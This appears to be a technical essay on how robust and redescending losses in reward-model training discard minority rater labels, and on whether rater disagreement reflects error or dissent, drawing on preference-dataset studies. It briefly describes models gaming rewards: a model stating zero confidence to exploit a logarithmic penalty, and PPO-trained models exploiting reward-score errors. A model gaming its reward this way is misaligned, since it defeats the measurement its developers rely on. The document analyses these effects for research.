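At a prediction of 92%, the labels for B have a residual above the cutoff and get zero weight. Only labels for A remain, so the prediction goes to 100%. Starting from 50% adds one step, because all labels have equal weight there and the first fit gives 70%. If the model starts below about 29%, the labels for A lose so much weight that the labels for B outweigh them despite being fewer, and the prediction falls to 0%.

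The biweight turns even a 50 to 50 split into a one-sided prediction. If half of the raters choose each reply and the predicted preference for A drifts to 51%, labels for A gain weight relative to labels for B, and the next fit is at about 52%. The drift continues until labels for B have no weight left. This happens with any cutoff between 0.5 and 1, so a developer can't prevent it by raising the cutoff slightly.

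### Redescending and proper are different properties

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) also gives the older name for this property, Fisher consistency, and restates Leonard Savage's theorem that every concave function on the interval from 0 to 1 generates a proper loss. The logistic loss is therefore one of many proper losses.

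The balance condition shows what they have in common. For the pulls to balance at the true share, whatever that share is, the pull must have the form

pull(p) = (1 − p) × h(p), where h(p) = h(1 − p).

The factor 1 − p is the logistic pull, and h discounts it. A proper loss can discount labels by any amount, as long as it discounts labels for A and labels for B equally at any given prediction. A loss is redescending if its pull falls towards zero as p does. A loss can have either property without the other, and the table contains all four combinations.

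Suppose 95% of raters choose A and the model predicts exactly that, so p = 0.95. Under the logistic loss, a label for B pulls on the prediction 19 times as hard as a label for A, so five dissenting labels balance 95 agreeing ones. This imbalance keeps the prediction at 95%, but it also makes the loss vulnerable to wrong labels. The Brier score multiplies both pulls by 2p(1 − p), or 0.095. Each label then has less than a tenth of its logistic pull, but the ratio is still 19 to 1, so the prediction stays at 95%. The sigmoid loss gives the two kinds of label equal pull, so the 95 outweigh the five and the prediction keeps rising.

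Squared error on the probability, or the Brier score, is both a proper loss and an established robust one. Classification researchers call it the Savage loss when it is written as (1 + e^z)^(−2), where z is the margin. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) lists it among losses whose minimiser is the true probability, although it isn't convex. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) includes it in a family of bounded losses that reduce the weight of badly misclassified points, and compares that family to those of Huber and Tukey.

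Losses that are both proper and bounded have uses elsewhere in language-model training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that rewards a model for correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. The logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it is unbounded, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The bounded Brier penalty removes this incentive.

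An exact cutoff is harder to combine with properness. The biweight drops labels for B when the predicted probability of A passes 90% but keeps labels for A, so its discount is uneven. To treat both sides alike, it would have to drop every label on a pair once the predicted probability of either response passes 90%. If the rest of the discount were also even, the model could then learn a 70 to 30 split correctly, but it couldn't learn to distinguish a 92% majority from a 99% one.

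### One label per pair

Real datasets rarely have many labels on the same pair, and a reward model can't set each pair's scores separately. Under these conditions, a proper, redescending loss can still ignore a small group of raters.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with one label each. In 900 ordinary pairs, one reply has one more unit of detail than the other, and raters choose the more detailed reply 90% of the time. In the other 100 pairs, the user asks for something harmful. One reply refuses, and the other complies in full and has five more units of detail. Raters choose the refusal 90% of the time. The simplest reward model scores a reply by multiplying its detail by a single weight. A better one has a second weight that applies only when a reply complies with a harmful request.

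The table shows the predicted probability that a rater chooses the more detailed reply. Both models start with all weights at zero and train by plain gradient descent:

| Reward model | Loss | Ordinary pairs | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' actual choices | | 90% | 10% |
| Detail only | Logistic | 55% | 73% |
| Detail only | Brier score | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Detail and compliance | Logistic | 90% | 10% |
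| Detail and compliance | Brier score | 90% | over 99.99% |

The detail-only model can't fit both groups. Under the logistic loss, the 100 labels on harmful requests lower its prediction for ordinary pairs from 90% to 55%. Under the Brier score, it fits the ordinary pairs as if the other 100 didn't exist. That would be better if the 100 labels were mistakes, but here the model predicts with near certainty that raters want compliance with harmful requests.

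The model with two weights can fit both groups, and the expected loss is lowest when it does, under either loss. Training with the logistic loss reaches that fit. With the Brier score, the weight on detail at first grows faster than the correction for compliance, because 900 labels support it. The model soon becomes confident that compliant replies win, and the labels favoring refusals then have almost no effect on the weights. They eventually correct the model, but only after more than a thousand times as much training as it took to reach that point, and in practice training would have ended long before.

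The example shows that a proper loss guarantees the right proportion only if the model can represent it and training can reach it. It doesn't show how often such clusters get lost, because an optimiser that enlarges very small gradients could escape sooner, and a large language model has far more ways to separate the two groups than this toy model.

Every redescending loss carries some risk of this kind. The pull of a convex loss never weakens as the margin falls, so a redescending loss can't be convex and may have plateaus or several local minima. Non-convexity also provides the protection. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) tested a loss with adjustable convexity and concluded that non-convexity is crucial for robustness to outliers and label noise.

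### What later training does with a lost proportion

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what later training makes of a split between two replies. If a share p of raters prefers a reply and the reward model has learned that share, the best language model under the usual RLHF objective writes the reply with probability proportional to

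π_ref × p^(1/β).

Typical values of β, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, range from 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, training raises the ratio of the raters' shares to the tenth power. If the reference copy favours neither reply, a 70 to 30 split becomes a 99.98% preference for the majority's reply, and an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999%.

So at common settings, the trained model almost always writes the majority's choice, even if the reward model has learned the split perfectly. For a single pair, replacing the logistic loss with a symmetric one only raises that choice's share of outputs from 99.98% towards 100%. A developer who accepts this loses little if the reward model doesn't learn the split.

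The proportion matters when the developer wants the language model to reflect it. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one that rewards varied output, with strength α, and one that favours replies that are likely under the reference copy, with strength β. When α is 1 and the reference copy is neutral, the model writes each reply as often as raters prefer it. But the language model can reproduce only the proportion the reward model has learned. With an accurate reward model, it would write A 70% of the time. With one trained on the flip-noise likelihood with η at 20%, it would write A 83% of the time, and with one trained to a score gap of 5 with the sigmoid loss, more than 99%. Raising α further would bring these percentages closer to even, but it would do the same for pairs on which raters were unanimous.

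The reference copy can also distort the result. With β at 1 in the ordinary objective, the trained model's probabilities are the reference copy's multiplied by the reward model's, rescaled to add up to one. If the reference copy favours A by 90 to 10 and raters favour it by 70 to 30, the trained model produces A 95% of the time. In the extreme case, a lopsided reference copy leads the trained model to discard the minority's view altogether. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Preserving the split in the reward model is therefore necessary for proportional output but not sufficient.

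In practice, Slocum and colleagues' method did best with α somewhere between the usual β and 1, short of full proportionality, and quality fell at the high end. They suggest noise may be one reason. If raters disagree by mistake, exaggerating the majority's preference works like a majority vote and removes some of the errors. On that view, the 30% should get less than 30% of the output, though how much less depends on how many of them were wrong.

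Losing the proportion may also do harm when nobody wants varied output. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on datasets with several votes per pair, using either the share of votes or only the majority's choice as the label. On a split pair, majority labels set the same target as a symmetric loss, a probability of 100%, and the models trained on them learned larger score gaps. For models trained on MultiPref, majority labels raised accuracy on one benchmark from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered it on another from 59.3% to 57.1%. On the second benchmark, the Brier score also worsened from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50% for every pair would have scored.

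Fang and colleagues then tested the MultiPref reward models in two ways, with a larger reward model grading the results. The two versions did about equally well at picking the best of several replies. When a language model was trained on their scores with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the version with majority labels soon led to worse replies. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the language model exploiting errors in the scores. Picking the best reply uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on their size, so inflated gaps would matter only in the second test. But a third reward model, which learned from vote shares and also predicted how uncertain each score was, deteriorated under PPO too, so keeping the proportion evidently doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

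Many datasets discard the split before training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that dataset builders typically collapse several annotators' votes into one majority label, even though under the Bradley-Terry model the share of votes shows how small the gap between two replies is. A model trained on such labels with the logistic loss also learns that everyone prefers A.

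## Whether the labels alone can separate error from dissent

When raters split 70 to 30, a loss that learns a 100% preference for the majority's choice is right only if the other 30% made mistakes rather than meaning what they chose. Experiments with reversed labels assume mistakes, while the calculations for split pairs assumed that raters meant their choices. A developer with real labels doesn't know which applies, so the case for discarding minority labels depends on assumptions about how raters behave.

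### The argument for discarding

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Every pair has one true preference, which is the same for all raters.
- On every pair, wrong labels are less common than correct ones.
- Mistakes are equally likely whatever the pair and whoever the rater.
- Therefore, a label that contradicts a confident model is probably a mistake.

Nishimori and colleagues rely on versions of these premises, as do most of the noise-robust methods described so far.

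These premises aren't quite enough, because the model also has to be right. Suppose a model is confident about a group of pairs and has the true order on 95% of them. If raters make mistakes 20% of the time, a label that contradicts the model is a mistake with probability

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 83%.

If raters make mistakes only 5% of the time, then by the same calculation half of the discarded labels would be corrections of the model's errors. So even when all three premises hold, discarding works well only if the raters are less reliable than the model.

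### Contradiction without error

Assuming that there is one true preference is safest when the question has a correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that obscures a true label, such as variation from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines. It calls disagreement "signal" when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Preference datasets usually contain both kinds of task.

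Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label can also contradict the true order without being a mistake. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how often this happens in one artificial dataset. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement to score 300,000 pairs of replies, all written by the same language model. They then labelled the pairs twice, once by always preferring the higher-scoring reply and once by drawing each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the pairs.

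There were no human raters here, so none of these labels came from carelessness. The share depends on how far apart the scores are and would differ for other replies or another scoring model, so it isn't an estimate for human data. But it falls within the 20 to 40% that papers on robust training cite as the share of noisy pairs. When Aouad and colleagues added more of the randomly drawn labels, smaller reward models trained on them with the ordinary logistic loss still improved.

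Most of the contradicting labels probably belong to close pairs, where an accurate model isn't confident, so a cutoff would keep them. But a biweight with a cutoff of 0.9 would remove the twentieth rater's label in the earlier example, even though such labels occur exactly as often as the model predicts.

### Two worlds with identical labels

Raters comparing replies A and B might choose B about 30% of the time for either of two reasons. They might all prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time, or they might make no mistakes and 30% of them prefer B.

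| | World of slips | World of opposite views |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 70% | 70% |
| Two different raters agree | 58% | 58% |
| The same rater agrees with an earlier choice | 58% | 100% |
| Share of labels for B that are mistakes | 100% | 0% |

If the developer has one anonymous label per pair, the data from the two worlds have the same distribution. Any loss then produces the same reward model in both, whether it keeps the labels for B or discards them. Collecting more anonymous labels for the same pair doesn't help, because the share for A stays at 70% and the agreement between different raters stays at 58%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Any test that uses only anonymous choices must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

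Repeated labels from the same rater do separate the worlds. Saravanan and colleagues code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and write τ for the variance of the raters' average answers. This is the part of the disagreement that persists when the same people answer again. They show that

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement of raters with themselves) = τ/2.

If all disagreement comes from slips, both terms on the left are 42%, so τ is zero. If it all comes from opposite views, raters never disagree with themselves, so τ is 0.84.

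Repeated labels also can't separate the world of slips from a third world, in which every rater sees a difference in favour of A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference but must choose, so tosses a coin. A then gets 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%, and raters repeat their choice 58% of the time, both as in the world of slips. To tell the two apart, the developer has to let raters answer "no preference", which they would do 60% of the time in the third world and never in the world of slips.

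Repeating every comparison many times would be expensive, but the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could therefore repeat a small sample of comparisons to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset, or on one topic, is persistent. This estimate wouldn't identify which individual labels were mistakes.

### How often raters repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one of the few direct measurements of how consistently people judge chat replies. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%.

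If every change were an independent slip, 68% agreement would correspond to each rater choosing wrongly 20% of the time, which would strongly support the view that raters are unreliable. But some of the changes may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which presumably counts as a change. The sampling error is at least five points.

The study can't show how much disagreement persists, because each participant judged answers to different questions. A hypothetical pair shows what the two measurements together would reveal. Suppose 70% of labels favour A, and raters repeat their choice 68% of the time because they slip at a rate of 20%. Then about 17% of raters must prefer B, since

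0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70.

Some labels for B come from raters who prefer A and chose B by mistake (17% of all labels), and the rest come from raters who prefer B and chose it (13% of all labels). So 44% of the labels for B match the rater's preference, even though every rater makes mistakes one time in five. A loss that drops all labels for B would remove nearly as many honest labels as mistaken ones.

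Repeated judgements can also reveal answers that are neither errors nor dissent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, according to the paper, the content gives no basis for a stable preference. For example, one rater scored a greeting and its routine reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the rater seems to have switched between reasonable standards. A neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. The paper selected cases with large differences, so these counts don't show how common such instability is.

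High consistency isn't proof of a considered view either. Raters may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, so a mistake can look like a considered view. They may also misread the instructions the same way each time. According to the paper, consistency checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair and the rater

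In the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had first called a reply "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". If all changes were slips, the slip rates would be about 15% and 29% per rating. With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if close calls were as stable as clear ones.

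This kind of unevenness does little harm to the argument for discarding. An accurate model won't be confident about close pairs, so the loss will reject few labels there. Differences between raters in mistakes or standards are more serious. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of annotators with GPT-4 on 209 pairs, with verdicts of better, worse or the same. Trained internal annotators matched GPT-4 on 64% of the pairs and an external group on 44%. The comparison doesn't establish which group judged better. But a reward model trained mostly on the first group's labels would probably contradict the second group's labels more often, and a redescending loss would then reduce the second group's influence.

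Inconsistency can also push the average in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

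That result makes discarding labels harder to justify under either interpretation. If the removed answers were mistakes, mistakes had decided the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts, which contradicts the premise that correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every pair. If they were real opinions, the filter removed a more permissive view of harm. Part of the gap may also arise because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent. These are ratings of single prompts, so the figures may be different for comparisons.

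### Filtering raters instead of labels

Developers often know which rater gave each label, even when they have only one label per pair. They can therefore identify raters who disagree with others unusually often and remove all of those raters' labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested whether such filters remove careless raters or dissenting ones.

They needed data in which somebody had already identified the spammers by other means, such as attention checks and manual review. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable and still available. DICES-350 contains safety judgements on 350 items by 123 raters, including 19 spammers. The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their work, including 40 spammers. Every participant answered every question.

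Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways of scoring raters. MACE, a statistical model from 2013, infers a correct answer for each item and estimates how often each rater tries to give it. CrowdTruth measures a rater's agreement with other raters and gives disagreement less weight on ambiguous items. The simplest method averages a rater's Cohen's kappa with each of the other raters. The researchers removed progressively more raters, starting with the lowest-scoring, and tracked the effects.

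On the safety data, MACE and average kappa classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. On the survey, no filter ever beat removing nobody. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers most. Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average answers further from those of the honest raters, so the researchers recommend staying below 5%. On the safety data, that means removing at most six people, which leaves at least 13 of the 19 spammers.

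The filters failed partly because they were better suited to catching random answers, which wasn't how the spammers behaved. Most spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than honest raters because they gave nearly the same answer every time. To test this explanation, Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers. All three filters worked fairly well against those who answered at random. Other artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, so they agreed with many people, unlike an honest dissenter. Against these, average kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, while MACE was perfect on the safety data but failed on the survey.

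Preference comparisons change this result somewhat. If the interface shuffles the two replies, a rater who always clicks the left one chooses at random with respect to content. A redescending loss can reduce the weight of those labels when they contradict the model. But a rater who always picks the longer reply without reading it will often agree with a reward model that scores longer replies higher. The loss then preserves the weight of that rater's labels and reduces the influence of a careful rater who prefers a short answer.

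Neither dataset contains comparisons of replies, and the checks used to identify the spammers may have misjudged some people. The same test isn't possible on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered, because they have no labels marking spammers.

### Competence within groups

A filter is less likely to misclassify dissent as carelessness if it compares raters with people who share their outlook. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model built on this idea. Unlike MACE, which assumes that each item has one correct answer, NUTMEG allows one for each group of raters. It then estimates how reliably each rater gives their own group's answer.

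The model includes an unknown true answer for each item and group. A rater gives that answer with probability θ, the rater's competence, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always choosing "yes". The true answers, competences and habits are estimated together by finding values that make the observed labels likely.

Suppose five raters judge an item with two possible answers. Three belong to a majority group and choose A, and two belong to a minority group and choose B. All have a competence of 0.8 and guess evenly when they aren't trying, so each gives the true answer 90% of the time. If there is only one true answer, and A and B are equally likely beforehand, A has a probability of

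0.9³ × 0.1² / (0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.1³ × 0.9²) = 90%,

and the two labels for B look like errors. If each group has its own answer, the probability that the minority's answer is B is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 99%.

Both calculations use the same labels. If the two minority raters had disagreed with each other, the second calculation would have given 50%, so a dissenter needs support from someone else in the same group.

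Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, split 80 to 20 between two groups, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE and the other standard methods became less accurate about the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

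Small groups need many more labels. When 10% of answers were spam and the groups disagreed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to be 92% accurate about a minority that made up 30% of raters. For a minority of 10%, 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that accuracy. Preference datasets with one label per pair have far fewer labels than in either case.

Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's real politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on MACE's output or on the raw labels. For offensiveness ratings, the classifiers did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think that opinions about offensiveness in these data didn't vary systematically between their groups, which were based on age, gender, race and education.

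The method therefore depends on knowing which groups matter. It still assumes one true answer within each group, so it treats anyone who disagrees with their own group as mistaken. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could form groups from rating behaviour when they lack personal information about raters, but did not test this.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A more direct way to find out whether a label was a mistake is to ask the person who gave it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues did this in *VariErr NLI* (2024) for natural language inference, where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense.

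Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason. In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the statement follows from the text, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the reason. Another answered that it contradicts the text, because "5 or 6 cents" is not $5. That annotator later rejected the reason too, although two of the other three accepted it. The remaining answer, that the text gives only the lower end of the price, was not counted as an error.

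The annotators gave 878 different item-label combinations, and 129 of them (about 15%) were errors by this definition. Without these errors, the items still had 1.5 valid labels on average. Both errors and legitimate disagreement were therefore common, though the researchers had drawn the items from a collection selected for disagreement.

The dataset also allows a test of the argument's conclusion. The researchers trained a small language model on all the labels and ranked the labels by the average probability the model gave them during training. A redescending loss uses much the same information. Among the 100 labels with the lowest probabilities, only 24% were errors, compared with 15% in a random selection. Roughly half of the 100 were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer.

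Other methods did better. When the researchers ranked labels by how many of the other annotators accepted the reasons, 47% of the top 100 were errors. GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, reached 46%. Counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label gave 42%. However, using model confidence to break ties between labels with the same count produced the best overall ranking in the study.

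The small model was trained on only 500 items, so a large reward model might detect errors more reliably. The earlier test on HH-RLHF seemed to give a much better result, but it used GPT-4's opinion as the standard, while this test used whether the annotators stood by their own reasons.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data under two definitions of error. When they treated the consensus as the truth, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. Much of this difference is built in, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns. When they used each annotator's own later judgement instead, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators were therefore more likely to stand by their answers on the items where they more often disagreed with the consensus.

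Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth. They warn that a stable pattern doesn't prove a view is legitimate, because two annotators may share a bad shortcut, such as relying on word overlap. They also say that item difficulty, personal habits and passing mistakes can be impossible to separate in datasets with few raters and few repeated judgements.

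Collecting and checking reasons takes time. Each annotator in VariErr spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for only 500 items. A preference dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which already asks raters to justify their choices, would need only the second round. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to avoid both rounds of human work by having language models write reasons for the possible labels and then score them. Removing the errors the models found improved a classifier's match with the answers of 100 crowdworkers more than removing the errors the annotators had found in their own work. However, a score threshold that was too strict also discarded correct information.

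In Zuo and colleagues' work, the models wrote reasons for nearly every possible label, while the human annotators gave reasons for fewer than two of the three labels per item. A good reason from a language model shows that somebody could sensibly choose a label, but not that the rater who chose it had that reason or any other.

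## What is lost when dissent expresses a different value

Raters would still disagree even if a developer could remove every careless label. Some disagree because they hold different values, and a redescending loss may then discard a considered judgement about what an assistant should do. How serious that is depends on how much of the disagreement is about values, and on whether a majority of raters is entitled to decide for everyone.

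### Values, taste and ambiguity

Two raters have a value disagreement when they understand the request and the replies in the same way but weigh the considerations differently, for instance a user's freedom against harm to someone else. Ambiguous requests and differences in taste can produce the same labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of each. In one prompt, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The assistant introduces itself as a server in one reply and shows a command prompt in the other, so raters who disagree have probably read the request differently. An example of a difference in taste is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, with answers of 356 and 53 words. An example of a value disagreement is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The assistant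 describes some in one reply and objects in the other that there are none.

These disagreements call for different remedies. An assistant can ask what the user meant by a server, and a user who wants a shorter answer about necklaces can ask for one, but a clarification or a shorter answer does not settle whether it is acceptable to hit a dog.

A value should also persist after the rating is made. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the same rater may judge differently under different annotation conditions. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes. Some safety ratings do not survive rewording. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the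 same request. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Disagreement about a serious subject therefore does not always reflect different values.

### What preference raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two preference datasets. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and on 24% of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. The researchers developed ten categories of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes:

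| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
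| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements concern taste. Value disagreements are most likely among the safety refusals, which make up 16% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, or about 6% of all its pairs. The HelpSteer2 sample has none. These shares are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a redescending loss applied to ordinary chat data would mostly discard opinions about length and layout, and that any dissent over values it discarded would come from a small set of sensitive prompts.

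Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they inferred the causes from reading the pairs and did not ask the raters. A difference in length is a possible reason to disagree, but a rater may still have clicked carelessly. The last row also covers factual mistakes that one rater may have caught and another missed, so some of those labels are probably wrong.

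Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on every individual label, so the models could in principle have learned which pairs split the raters. They then tested whether a small score gap identified pairs on which raters had strong and opposite preferences. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a contested pair has a smaller score gap than an agreed one, was 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, where guessing gives 0.5. The models were no less confident on contested pairs than on settled ones, even though the logistic loss is proper. A redescending loss discards labels based on that same confidence, so it would be unlikely to spare the contested pairs.

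AI judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When raters were split between a reply that complied and one that refused, the judge picked the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. AI judges also scored the results of most experiments that applied noise-robust losses to language models, so a loss could have earned a higher win rate by discarding labels that favoured refusing.

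### Who disagrees about safety

The DICES datasets allow a closer look at safety, because many people rated each conversation and supplied demographic information. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Fleisig and colleagues used these safety data to test spam filters. Without the spammers, 104 raters remain, all in the United States. If a rater found any of 16 possible problems in a conversation, it counted as unsafe for that rater.

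Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference.

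Most differences between groups are less clear. Homan and colleagues combined the 350 conversations with another 990, which gave them 252 raters. They found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they accounted for other characteristics, but combinations of race and gender mattered more. For example, they estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to see a problem.

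Demographic groups lean in different directions, but members of the same group still often disagree with each other. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everybody else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.26 for white men, 1.20 for Latina women and 0.54 for Asian women. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. But even they agreed with each other only weakly, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

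Ratings can also differ by age. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports that two raters aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the highest offensiveness score. Most raters aged 45 and above gave it the lowest, though one in their fifties gave it the highest.

We can't tell from these studies how much of the disagreement is sincere. Aroyo et al. and Prabhakaran et al. both say that separating valuable disagreement from error needs more work. The screening may also have removed some dissenters, as spam filters can. Homan et al. flagged raters partly for disagreeing unusually often, though they inspected each flagged rater by hand before excluding 31.

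The broadest evidence on preferences between chatbots comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries of birth talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversies, and rated the replies on a slider. The researchers then simulated panels that chose one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white Americans produced a slightly better average outcome for the US population than a representative panel of 100, but it left non-white people worse off, which would not show in an evaluation that reported only the average.

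Kirk and colleagues also found that no model satisfied a majority. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random. This could happen without a conflict of values, since different models may write better replies on different topics.

### A majority vote on hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what a classifier learns when it is trained on the majority label for posts that annotators disagreed about. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

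Muhumuza and colleagues take this share as a sign that annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. The figure alone is weak evidence, because three labels form three pairs and an even spread would put about a third of two-way disputes at this boundary. Annotators also disagreed most often about posts with an "offensive" majority (67.9%, against 35.5% for "normal" ones), but "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so a mistake in either direction produces a dispute.

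The better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who disagreed at the boundary, 58.2% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some highlighted identical words. These annotators evidently read the same passage and judged it differently. This makes inattentive reading less likely, though an annotator could highlight an obvious slur and still choose a label hastily.

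The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, and scored each against the majority label:

| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in wrong answers at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator modelled separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

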